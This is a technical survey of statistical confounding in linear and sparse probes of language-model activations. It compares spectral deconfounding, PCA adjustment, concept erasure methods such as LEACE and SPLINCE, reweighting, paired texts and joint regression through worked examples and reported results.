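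Other models have similar components. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the first component holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, moved the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted next-token distribution. The change averaged 0.12 nats (a unit of information) for the eight directions with the most variance and 0.56 nats for random directions.

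A cap could also protect a heavily penalised probe from noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the components' sample covariances with birth year. Even if the top component in Llama were unrelated to birth year, its sample covariance would typically be about $\sqrt{25{,}570}/\sqrt{8{,}000} \approx 1.8$. A useful component with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.3 with birth year would have a covariance of only 0.6, so noise along the top component could dominate the probe. Capping the variance at 10 would reduce that noise to 0.0007 and leave the useful component unchanged. Such noise may partly explain why intervention loss on Llama rose again when the ridge penalty became too large, though Emneby and colleagues did not test this.

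The usual cap at the median singular value is riskier, because it equalises the whole upper half of the spectrum. Suppose the median variance were 0.1. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, plain ridge keeps 76% of the least-squares weight on a component with variance 4 and 1.6% on one with variance 0.02, a ratio of 48. Trimming at the median reduces the ratio to about 5, which no penalty can raise further, and whitening reduces it to 1. A median cap would therefore remove much of ridge's protection against low-variance directions.

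A direction's variance, whether high or low, isn't enough to determine whether a model uses it. Quemy found that GPT-2 small needs roughly 400 directions to predict the next token nearly as well as usual, and most of them rank low in variance. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, by contrast, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that matter most for the output. On Mistral, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found only 4% overlap between the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best predict a later layer.

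Capping only the few unusually large singular values therefore seems safer than capping at the median if a researcher wants weights that also pass an intervention test. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, shrinking the six largest singular values was enough to handle three confounders. These calculations are for ridge and are only a rough guide to sparse probes, because a lasso on neurons or latents penalises columns rather than singular directions.

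## Where does the low-rank assumption fail for activations?

Capping the largest singular values helps only if confounders made them large. Under the low-rank assumption, a few hidden factors each affect many columns, so they add a few strong directions to the data. Most of the bias lies along those directions. Ancestry in a table of gene measurements probably behaves like this. Activations can break the assumption in at least six ways.

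### The concept itself has high variance

In the earlier example with one concept and one confounder, the two had a correlation of 0.8 and the confounder shifted the activations ten times as far ($|a| = 1$, $|g| = 10$). The top principal component then lies 4.6 degrees from the confounder's direction, and removing it improves the difference in means a great deal. Now swap the lengths, so that the concept is the strong one. In coordinates along $a$ and $g$, the covariance matrix becomes

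$$\begin{pmatrix} 101 & 8 \\ 8 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its top component lies 4.6 degrees from the concept. The table gives the angle between the difference in means and the concept's encoding direction.

| Case | No adjustment | Top component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong confounder ($\lvert a\rvert = 1$, $\lvert g\rvert = 10$) | 83° | 4.6° |
| Strong concept ($\lvert a\rvert = 10$, $\lvert g\rvert = 1$) | 4.6° | 85° |

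In the second case, the remaining vector has about 0.03% of its original length, so in a real sample it would be mostly noise. The two covariance matrices have the same eigenvalues, so you can't tell from the singular values whether the adjustment works or destroys the concept.

Trimming is much safer here than PCA adjustment. Suppose one neuron carries the concept, which moves its activation up or down by 10, and every direction has background noise of variance 1. The neuron's correlation with the label is 0.995. PCA adjustment deletes the neuron. Trimming caps all variances at 1, which leaves a correlation of 0.71 between the transformed neuron and the transformed label, and a stronger concept wouldn't lower this further. With 200 texts, an unrelated neuron would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.07 by chance, so the lasso would still find the right neuron.

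Ćevid and colleagues think it very unlikely that the sparse coefficients line up with the leading singular vectors. *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) makes a similar assumption, called generic orientation, that the coefficients have no particular relationship to the covariance of the predictors if the predictors cause the response. That seems reasonable when the coefficients don't depend on how the predictors vary. But a concept such as toxicity shifts the activations, so it contributes to their covariance, and a strong enough concept will turn the leading singular vector towards its own direction.

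Janzing and Schölkopf also show that if the response causes the predictors, the data look the same as if the response were a copy of a hidden confounder. For a toxicity probe, the label is then $H$ in the regression model, and the concept's whole effect on the activations counts as confounding. The concept survives the adjustment only to the extent that it affects few columns or is too weak to reach the top of the spectrum.

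Removing components from real embeddings can also remove the concept being probed. When Kiepura and colleagues removed two components from embeddings of Swiss legal texts, this removed most of the information about each text's language. They wanted that result, but someone probing for language would have lost most of the signal they needed.

A network can also use strong directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model in which an attention head had to respond to particular pairs of features. The top singular vectors of the matrix that the head uses to compare tokens lined up with the most important pair. They found evidence of the same alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. But these are singular vectors of the weights, so the result doesn't show which directions are strongest in the activations.

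### The confounder has low variance

A cap has no effect on a confounder that lies among the weaker directions. The football example had equal background noise in every direction. With uneven noise, the bias from a single confounder is

$$b = \frac{\delta\,\Sigma_E^{-1}\gamma}{1 + \gamma^\top \Sigma_E^{-1}\gamma},$$

where $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the background. This divides the confounder's effect along each principal direction of the background by the noise variance there. Suppose a confounder has an effect of 0.1 along a noisy direction with variance 100, and also 0.1 along a quiet one with variance 0.01. Then $b$ is $0.0005\,\delta$ along the noisy direction and $5\,\delta$ along the quiet one. The quiet direction has a total variance of only 0.02, so trimming will probably leave it alone. Yet the bias reproduces half of the variance of the confounder's effect on the response.

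Janzing and Schölkopf describe two extremes. When the background noise is equal in all directions, a single confounder pushes the regression weights towards the first principal component. When the gaps between the background's variances are much larger than the confounder's own contribution, the weights shift towards the low-variance components and can end up close to the last principal component. Activation spectra are uneven enough for the second case to be a concern. A penalty on large weights gives some protection, because a fit that uses a low-variance direction needs a large weight, but whitening removes this protection.

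One concept is often another's confounder, so it would help to know where typical concepts lie in the spectrum. The broadest measurements come from research on how to measure angles between concepts.

A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that we could transform the rows by any invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose without changing any score. But this can change the angles and variances, so at the final layer, the model's predictions alone don't determine which directions have high variance.

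They resolve this with a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. English versus French and male versus female are such a pair. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are unrelated. One inner product that then works is

$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v ,$$

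where $\gamma$ here stands for a random row of the unembedding matrix. In Llama-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues built each concept direction from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", which also avoids a kind of confounding. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick that up, but an average of differences between translated words would not. They do not cover the activations of intermediate layers.

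Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether this inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened each language's space with the covariance of its unembedding rows, aligned the two spaces, and compared the result with alignment alone. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time with the real eigenvectors and 51.0% with the random ones ($p = 0.95$ for the difference). They conclude that any benefit comes from damping strong directions in general, but both figures are so close to 50% that whitening showed hardly any benefit.

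They also measured where 27 word-level concepts lie in the spectrum of 17 models. Each concept direction was the average difference between the final-layer activations of paired words. Their measure, the Gini deviation, is negative when the high-variance directions hold a smaller share of a vector's squared length than of the variance. It was negative in all 17 models and averaged $-0.282$.

That figure should be compared with the score of a random vector, which is also negative because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions. In the Qwen models, random vectors scored between $-0.16$ and $-0.21$, and the concept directions scored 0.05 to 0.21 lower. But some of the supporting evidence looks weaker against this baseline, because the weights of linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B scored $-0.185$, while random vectors in that model scored $-0.175$.

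A second measure compares concepts directly with random vectors. On average, the concepts lay more in the low-variance directions than the random vectors did, except in the two Llama 3.2 models, where there was almost no difference, and in OLMoE, where the concepts lay less in those directions.

Acharya and colleagues also trained probes for part of speech on two sets of directions, the tenth with the most variance and the tenth with the least. The high-variance set did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the two Qwen 2.5 models, the low-variance set did better, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. The low-variance set also did better on Chinese text in a Qwen 3 model where the high-variance set had done better on English. All of these probes did much worse than a probe on all directions, so grammatical information is spread over the whole spectrum, with slightly more in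 the high-variance directions.

All these measurements are of the unembedding matrix's spectrum, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of activations may have a different structure. Activations may vary a lot along a direction in which the matrix's rows vary little. If activations did have the same structure, trimming might be good at removing grammatical confounders but bad at removing confounders of meaning, which would lie in the same low-variance directions as the target.

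The theory of Park and colleagues gives a reason to expect Acharya and colleagues' result whatever the activations' own variances are. In this theory, the direction by which a concept shifts the final activations is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ times the concept's direction among the unembedding rows. Suppose the concept's unembedding direction has equal parts along two principal directions, in which the rows have variances 4 and 0.25. More than 99% of the squared length of the resulting activation direction then lies along the low-variance one. Acharya and colleagues found this contrast, with word differences in the unembedding matrix leaning towards high-variance directions and activation differences towards low-variance ones. Their study shows that a concept can easily lie outside the top of a spectrum, but it doesn't establish how often a cap on activations would miss a confounder.

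### The confounder affects only a few columns

Whether confounding is dense depends on both the confounder and the features used as columns. For example, an attribute that slightly shifts thousands of neurons may be represented by a single SAE latent.

Suppose one latent tracks toxicity and another tracks football, each with as much noise as signal, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8. With unlimited data, least squares gives the football latent 59% as much weight as the toxicity latent. If the remaining latents have variance 1, capping the variance of every direction at 1 doesn't change this ratio. The lasso on the trimmed data then drops the football latent only when the penalty is large enough to remove more than half of the toxicity latent's weight. When the confounder was spread over 1,000 neurons, each irrelevant neuron got only about a thirty-fifth as much weight as a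 relevant one.

In simulations by Guo and colleagues, confounders that affected only 5% of the columns were still dense enough for spectral deconfounding. In an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, 5% is 800 latents. The probes of Mueller and colleagues needed only about ten latents per concept, so a typical confounder may affect far fewer than 800.

The method needs a set of columns in which the concept is sparse and the confounder isn't. Genetics gives a reason to expect this asymmetry, since ancestry and the effect of a single gene are different kinds of thing. Toxicity and football are both attributes of a text, so there is no similar reason to expect one to be sparse and the other not. An autoencoder that gives one of them its own latent will probably do the same for the other, and a layer that spreads one over many neurons will probably spread both.

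Spectral deconfounding may still suit some targets. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons dedicated to French text, and a diffuse attribute such as formality or writing quality could plausibly confound a probe for French. This seems like the best case for the method, but one would have to check each pair of attributes.

### Many confounders and no gap in the spectrum

A text's topic, language, register, author, length and source can all vary with a label. If there are many such attributes and their strength decreases gradually, the singular values also decline gradually, and no small set of directions contains most of the bias.

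Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how many principal components are needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance at each layer of several language models. The number declined smoothly from layer to layer in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, but in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia it fell to very few in the middle layers and recovered near the end.

Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincided with extreme values in a few coordinates, which suggests that it does not reflect the few strong factors that the theory assumes. Delisle and Tan show that in Llama-3.1-8B, the top component holds 97% of the variance across all tokens but only 3% once they drop the first token of each text. The large gap in that model is therefore due to a single position, and the remaining tokens have no dominant component. This probably explains why Li and Subramani saw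 no collapse in Llama, since they took their activations from words inside sentences.

When the spectrum has no gap, trimming can shrink the concept along with the confounders. In a made-up spectrum of 1,000 directions, where the variance along the $i$-th is proportional to $1/i$, a cap at the median reduces the total variance by 77%. The cap lowers the variance along half of the directions, whereas in the football example it lowered the variance along one and left the rest nearly unchanged. A confounder spread evenly over this spectrum therefore loses 77% of its variance, and so does a concept spread in the same way. The adjustment amounts to a milder form of whitening, which may still be useful against a bias towards high-variance cues but no longer separates the confounders from the concept.

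PCA adjustment works less well on a gradual spectrum, because there is no natural cutoff for how many components to remove. The more components a researcher removes, the more likely they are to remove the concept too.

### The top component comes from the network's own machinery

Massive activations are the clearest case of a strong direction that isn't a confounder. Delisle and Tan explain that early feed-forward layers produce these extreme values, which help create attention sinks (tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their meaning). Li and Subramani measured values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40.

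A very rare value can dominate the variance. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there, that coordinate has a variance of about 64,000, and the first principal component points almost exactly along it.

Dropping the first token doesn't always prevent this. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen-2.5-7B, the top component still held 99.7% of the variance afterwards. Khan and colleagues removed a single dominant component from emotion vectors in two smaller Qwen2.5 models, and it may well have been of this kind.

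Newer architectures may not eliminate massive activations either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the information they use to make predictions. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel, again at the first token and in a fixed coordinate. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made them larger, which suggests that they are useful to the network.

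A researcher using PCA adjustment may see one huge singular value, remove one component and wrongly conclude that the confounding is gone, when football, language and all the other confounders remain. Capping only the unusually large singular values can fail in the same way, because a single outlier may make the others look ordinary. Capping at the median works better here because one extreme value barely changes the median.

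The same component causes a different problem when the columns are SAE latents. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. Each autoencoder reconstructed the top component from its own set of partly aligned latents, usually 38 to 106. Almost none of these matched a latent in another run. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. If a sparse probe selects one of these unmatched latents, the choice may therefore reflect the autoencoder's seed more than the concept.

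Some latents are also active on most tokens. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues' (2025) finding that Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, contains pairs of these dense latents that point in opposite directions along the top component. A factor shared across these latents' columns need not reflect a topic or writing style.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the top component before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. This is PCA adjustment with one component, applied at an earlier stage. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents aligned with the top component from the ranking worked about as well and requires no change to the autoencoder. A sparse probe could benefit from either step, though neither is a correction for confounding. Delisle and Tan also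 cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening the activations improved sparse probing of SAE latents even though the autoencoders reconstructed the activations less faithfully.

### Heavy tails and concepts that aren't linear

The main theorem assumes Gaussian data, and activations can be very far from Gaussian. An SAE latent that is 1 on 3 texts out of 1,000 and 0 on the rest is 18 standard deviations above its mean whenever it is active, which a normal variable would essentially never reach. With so few active texts, chance can determine the latent's covariance with the label, and the theorem's error rate may poorly predict the error in a sample of ordinary size.

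A few extreme rows may do less harm to the trim transform than one might expect. If one row out of 1,000 has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, and all other directions have variance 1, the top left singular vector lies almost entirely on that row. The other singular values are around $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, so the cap multiplies the row's activations and its label by about 0.004, which nearly deletes the row from the fit. A researcher would probably want this for a sink token, but not for a rare, genuine example of the concept.

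Non-linear structure is harder to deal with. Suppose toxicity looks different in comments about football, so that the activations contain an interaction:

$$x = y\,a + h\,g + y h\,c + e ,$$

with $y$ and $h$ equal to $\pm 1$ as before. Toxicity then shifts the activations along $a + c$ in football comments and along $a - c$ in all others. No adjustment of singular values can recover "the" toxicity direction, because there are two. Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction for promoting a concept changes with the context suggests that such interactions are common.

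It is less clear how often a linear probe misses a concept altogether. Li and Subramani probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear probes predicted inflection well at every layer, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English. Their accuracy on the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. Li and Subramani interpret this decline as a shift towards non-linear encoding.

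But a small neural network probe was only slightly more accurate at most depths, and it gained even more on a control task with random labels. The paper also notes that predicting dictionary forms may be harder than predicting inflections because there are far more dictionary forms. Most of the decline could therefore come from information becoming weaker or harder to read by any method, rather than being stored in a curved form.

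### Checks to run before adjusting

The quickest check is a scree plot, which shows the singular values in descending order. If a few of them stand well above a smooth curve, the data have strong shared factors, though these don't necessarily bias the coefficients. One enormous value suggests massive activations, in which case it makes sense to drop the first token, or the rows and coordinates with extreme values, and plot again. If the curve is smooth from the start, trimming will act as a general reweighting.

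It also helps to see how widely the top components load on the columns. For a component $v$ of length 1, a simple count of the columns involved is

$$N(v) = \frac{1}{\sum_j v_j^4} .$$

$N(v)$ is 1 if a single column has all the weight and $p$ if all $p$ columns have equal weight. A random direction gives about $p/3$. In the football example, $N(v)$ would be 1,000 for the top component, and it would be near 1 for an outlier coordinate. The same formula applied to a left singular vector counts the rows involved, so it reveals components that come from a handful of tokens. Reading the texts that score highest and lowest on a component can suggest what it represents, and Yoo and Skapars had a language model do this.

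A third number to compute is the probe's overlap with the top $k$ components,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le k} (v_i \cdot w)^2}{\|w\|_2^2} ,$$

which is about $k/p$ for a random vector $w$. If the overlap is tiny, the adjustment won't remove much from this particular probe directly, though it may still change which columns a refitted lasso selects. A large overlap is ambiguous. In both rows of the table at the start of this section, the difference in means has more than 99% of its squared length along the top component, and removing that component rescues one and ruins the other. So the overlap indicates how much is at stake, and a researcher needs some other evidence, such as texts in which the concept and the suspected confounder disagree, to know whether the adjustment will help.

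There is also a formal test for confounding that uses only the spectrum. Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, consider many independent hidden sources that affect both the predictors and the response. In their model, confounding pushes the least-squares weights towards low-variance directions. Let $\tilde w$ be the weight vector scaled to length 1, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the $d$ predictors, and $\tau$ the average of the inverse eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The test statistic is

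$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big(\tilde w^\top \Sigma^{-1} \tilde w - \tau\big) .$$

The test checks whether $T$ is unusually high for the actual weights compared with 1,000 random directions. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, $\tau$ is 0.625, and $T$ is $0.27$ for a weight vector along the lower-variance direction and $-0.27$ for one along the higher-variance direction.

In simulations with 10,000 rows and 10 to 100 predictors, the test usually detected confounding that accounted for more than about 60% of the squared length of the weights. A related estimate of confounding strength also gave plausible results on wine data, where the response was a taste score and the predictors were 11 chemical measurements. The estimate was zero with all 11 measurements. It rose to 0.62 when Janzing and Schölkopf hid alcohol content, which has the largest influence on taste, and stayed at or near zero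 when they hid any other measurement.

The test is poorly suited to activation probes. Overfitting, like confounding, pushes weights into low-variance directions, and even with ten predictors the test needed about 10,000 rows to avoid too many false alarms. A probe on thousands of coordinates would probably fail the test with or without confounding. The test also assumes that the true coefficients point in a random direction, which conflicts with sparsity.

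A test that looks only for high values of $T$ would also miss the kind of confounding that trimming removes, which makes $T$ low. If football alone determined the weights in the earlier example, they would lie along the strongest direction, where $\tilde w^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tilde w$ is $1/11$ and $\tau$ is nearly 1, so $T$ would be unusually low. A test for both unusually high and unusually low values would catch this case. Janzing and Schölkopf's earlier method, which handles a single confounder, allows for both possibilities because it fits the whole pattern of weights across the spectrum.

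Both methods also require that the response doesn't cause the predictors. A label that comes from the text violates this condition in the way described for strong concepts, so even a perfectly balanced toxicity dataset could look purely confounded. The test makes more sense for a target that the network produces later, such as a refusal, with the activations first reduced to a few principal components. Leaving out some components doesn't change the least-squares weights on the others, because principal components are uncorrelated.

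## Is it better to adjust for a confounder that has been named?

Adjusting for a named confounder is usually better, provided the labels for it are accurate. A researcher who knows which comments are about football doesn't have to guess whether the strongest direction in the data comes from football or from toxicity. But some methods that use such labels remove part of the concept along with the confounder, and others fail if even a few labels are wrong.

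### Erasing an attribute

Concept erasure edits activations so that a probe can no longer read a chosen attribute from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Giving football comments the same average activation as all other comments therefore hides football from every linear probe. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does this while changing the activations least.

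For a yes-or-no attribute $z$, let $c$ be the covariance of the activations with $z$, which is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Let $w_z = \Sigma_x^{-1}c$ be the least-squares probe for $z$. The edit is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w_z\cdot(x-\bar x)}{w_z\cdot c}\;c .$$

LEACE estimates the attribute with a probe and subtracts a proportional amount of the difference in means. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, the probe $w_z$ will fit noise, so the edit may make football undetectable in the training texts but leave it detectable in new ones.

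Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then fitted a classifier for the person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between its success rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

### Why erasure removes part of the concept

In the earlier example, the confounder shifts activations ten times as far as the concept does, the two have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Suppose the concept is toxicity and the confounder is football. Football comments are toxic more often than other comments, so the average activations of the two groups also differ along the toxicity direction $a$, and LEACE has to remove that difference too. The table gives each group's average position along $a$.

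| Comment | Share of texts | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, football | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Toxic, other | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Harmless, football | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Harmless, other | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The difference in means now lies 3.4 degrees from $a$ instead of 83, but it has only 36% of its original length along $a$. In general, if LEACE can recover the confounder accurately, it leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the concept's mean difference, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the concept and the confounder. At a correlation of 0.99, that share is 2%.

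The edit also creates a new problem for monitoring. Any linear score on the edited activations has zero correlation with football, although toxicity has a correlation of 0.8 with it. This is possible only if football comments score lower than equally toxic comments on other topics. In this example, football lowers the score by 0.8 times as much as toxicity raises it, so the monitor gives a toxic football comment nearly the same score as a harmless comment on another topic.

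One remedy is to compute the edit from a subset of texts in which toxicity and football are uncorrelated, then apply it to all the texts. The vector $c$ is then football's own direction $g$, and LEACE leaves toxicity unchanged.

Another approach explicitly protects the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, which erases the attribute while leaving the activations' covariance with the target label unchanged. Among edits that do both, it changes the activations the least. It did better than earlier erasure methods on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns.

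However, SPLINCE preserves too much for finding a concept direction. It preserves the covariance with the label, which is proportional to the difference in means, so the difference in means doesn't change. In the football example, it stays 83 degrees from $a$ and keeps all of football's contribution.

SPLINCE and LEACE also discard the same information, so an unpenalised probe refitted after either edit makes the same predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters find that the choice matters when the new probe has an L1 or L2 penalty, or when the later layers stay frozen. Sparse probes have a penalty, so the choice matters for them. In the football example, SPLINCE leaves a difference in means about 22 times as long as LEACE does, and the same ridge penalty would shrink the LEACE probe much more. SPLINCE can fail when applied in a network's middle layers.

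Neither method hides an attribute from a non-linear probe. If half the football comments sat at $-3$ along some direction, half at $3$, and all other comments at 0, the averages would match, but a small neural network could still tell the two groups apart. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, deal with this by repeatedly training a non-linear probe and moving the activations against it. They restrict each step to directions in which similar natural activations vary, to avoid damaging other concepts. They point out that researchers usually don't know which other concepts need protecting, so they can't add them all as constraints.

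Projecting an attribute out of a vector also distorts comparisons based on angles, because it shortens the vector and so increases its cosine similarity to everything else it resembled. If the attribute accounted for 36% of the squared length, the remaining vector has 80% of the original length, and its cosine similarities with directions perpendicular to the attribute grow by a quarter. In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) derived this effect for models that embed images and text together, where removing one bias can amplify others that nobody was checking. They propose rotating the vector instead, which keeps its length.

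A probe's score is a dot product, so this rescaling doesn't change it. But PCA adjustment is also a projection, so the same effect may partly explain why Khan and colleagues' emotion vectors became more similar to a sentiment direction.

### Balancing, editing and pairing texts

A researcher can change the data instead of editing the activations. Of 1,024 texts in the football example, about 461 are toxic and about football, 461 are harmless and about something else, and the other two groups have 51 each. Keeping 51 from every group removes the correlation, so the difference in means points along $a$, but only 204 texts remain. Giving the four groups equal total weight uses all 1,024 texts and is about as precise as having 370 balanced texts. Fotouhi and colleagues used this kind of reweighting to adjust their toxicity study for topic.

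Balancing usually works well when it is possible, as in Klein's experiments with uncorrelated training data. But it requires some texts in which the concept or the confounder is present without the other. If every toxic comment is about football and no harmless one is, no weighting can separate toxicity from football.

It can be better to adjust for a named confounder by editing the texts. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a test on biographies of nurses and professors, where gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the texts, then trained a probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. On texts without the correlation, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst combination of gender and profession. On layer 4, the accuracy was 86.5%.

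They compared this with removing gender-related SAE latents from the network. When they removed only latents after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, accuracy was 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group. Deleting words from the text seems hard to improve on when only a few words carry the confounder. It wouldn't work for football, because deleting the football words from a football comment would leave little text.

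Paired texts can remove even confounders that nobody has thought of. If two texts differ only in the concept, subtracting their activations cancels everything they share. In the linear model, the difference is exactly $2a$. However, it is difficult to write pairs that differ in nothing else.

Even shared content doesn't always cancel, because a network may represent combinations of attributes. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) studied probes trained without labels on contrast pairs, such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". One such method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite answers. They added one random word, such as "banana", to half of the prompts and a different word to the rest. Although both versions in a pair had the same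 word, CCS's accuracy was only 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Their method, Cluster-Norm, works in three steps:

1. Average the two activation vectors in each pair, and group the averages with a clustering algorithm.
2. Within each cluster, rescale the "positive" versions to mean 0 and variance 1, and do the same separately for the "negative" versions.
3. Train the probe on the rescaled pairs.

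This didn't require anyone to label the random words. With Mistral-7B, it raised CCS's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a simpler method, which splits the pair differences along their top principal component, from 0.51 to 0.81.

However, a supervised logistic regression already had an accuracy of 0.94. The random word was unrelated to the right answer, so it distracted probes that pick up any strong contrast but didn't confound a probe trained with labels. Cluster-Norm therefore solves a somewhat different problem from the football one. Cluster-Norm made no difference when the researchers varied the prompt instructions, because there was no separate distracting feature to remove.

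Clustering could help with football too. If the clusters matched the topics exactly, subtracting each cluster's average would leave a difference in means along $a$, with 36% of its original length. But without contrast pairs, the clusters might separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and the subtraction would then remove the concept. Laurito and colleagues avoid this by clustering the average of each pair, assuming that it contains no information about which version is true.

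### Looking for a direction that contexts share

These corrections still assume that toxicity has one direction. If toxicity interacts with football, as in the previous section's example, it has two directions, $a + c$ and $a - c$. Comparing toxic with harmless comments within each topic cancels football's own effect and gives each direction separately, and the average of the two is $a$.

Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), from *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2026), similarly fits one direction shared by all contexts and further directions specific to each context. In tests on subject-verb agreement and harmful prompts, with several strengths of correlation between the concept and the context, it worked for both reading and changing the concept after the data shifted. The fitted model can also be used to check whether one direction is enough.

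Adjusting for a named confounder is sometimes clearly not better. Shafran and Geva sampled eight neutral contexts per concept and computed the direction that best promoted the concept in each. The cosine similarity between directions from different contexts stayed below 0.2. If eight directions had pairwise similarities of 0.2, their average would have a similarity of only 0.55 with each. A direction taken from one context kept only 10–40% of its alignment in another.

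A shared direction may also differ from the one the network relies on in a given context. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied vectors that drive a model's performance on tasks it learns from examples in the prompt. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Other vectors, chosen for their stability across formats, steered the model better in new formats and languages, but worse when the format stayed the same. A direction that works across contexts may therefore have a weaker effect in each context than a direction specific to it.

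### Predicting activations from several labels

Shen and colleagues regress activations on several labelled attributes and call this regression an encoding probe. To measure one attribute's separate contribution, they drop it, refit the probe, and see how much the unexplained variance increases.

In the football example, the variance explained by each set of labels, in units of one coordinate's noise, is:

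| Labels in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Toxicity and football | 101 |
| Football only | 100.64 |
| Toxicity only | 65 |

When toxicity is the only label in the regression, it seems to explain 65 units, but 64 of them come from football. This is because the coefficient on toxicity is $a + 0.8g$, which has a squared length of $1 + 64$. With both labels in the regression, removing toxicity reduces the total explained by only 0.36 units, while removing football reduces it by 36. The joint regression's coefficients are exactly $a$ and $g$, so with enough data it recovers the encoding direction of both attributes.

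Shen and colleagues applied this method to wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes, using the best layer for each task, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet dropping the phonetic features hurt the reconstruction more than dropping the speaker labels did. In BERT, grammatical features still contributed when the regression included a vector for each word, so BERT's grammatical information isn't just word identity.

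These contributions depend on how one describes each attribute. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original value. An attribute missing from the regression can also still confound the others.

The joint regression could help choose columns for a sparse probe. In the earlier example with five relevant neurons among 1,000, ranking by difference in means found only three of them. The joint regression's toxicity coefficients correspond to a shift of 0.5 for all five and zero for the rest. With 1,024 texts, the largest value arising by chance among the other 995 would be around 0.35, so most or all of the five would rank highest.

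A comparison with spectral adjustment shows how much the label can add. The table repeats the case of a strong confounder and the case with the strengths swapped. It gives the angle between $a$ and the direction estimated from unlimited data.

| Case | No adjustment | Top component removed | LEACE | Joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong confounder | 83° | 4.6° | 3.4° | 0° |
| Strong concept | 4.6° | 85° | 12° | 0° |

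Removing the top component needs no labels and does nearly as well as LEACE when the confounder is strong. If the concept is strong instead, removing that component destroys the concept, and LEACE is worse than doing nothing. The best linear reading of football then responds about twice as much to toxicity as to football, so erasing it removes 87% of the difference in means along $a$. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by estimating the two concepts together and removing only the spurious one.

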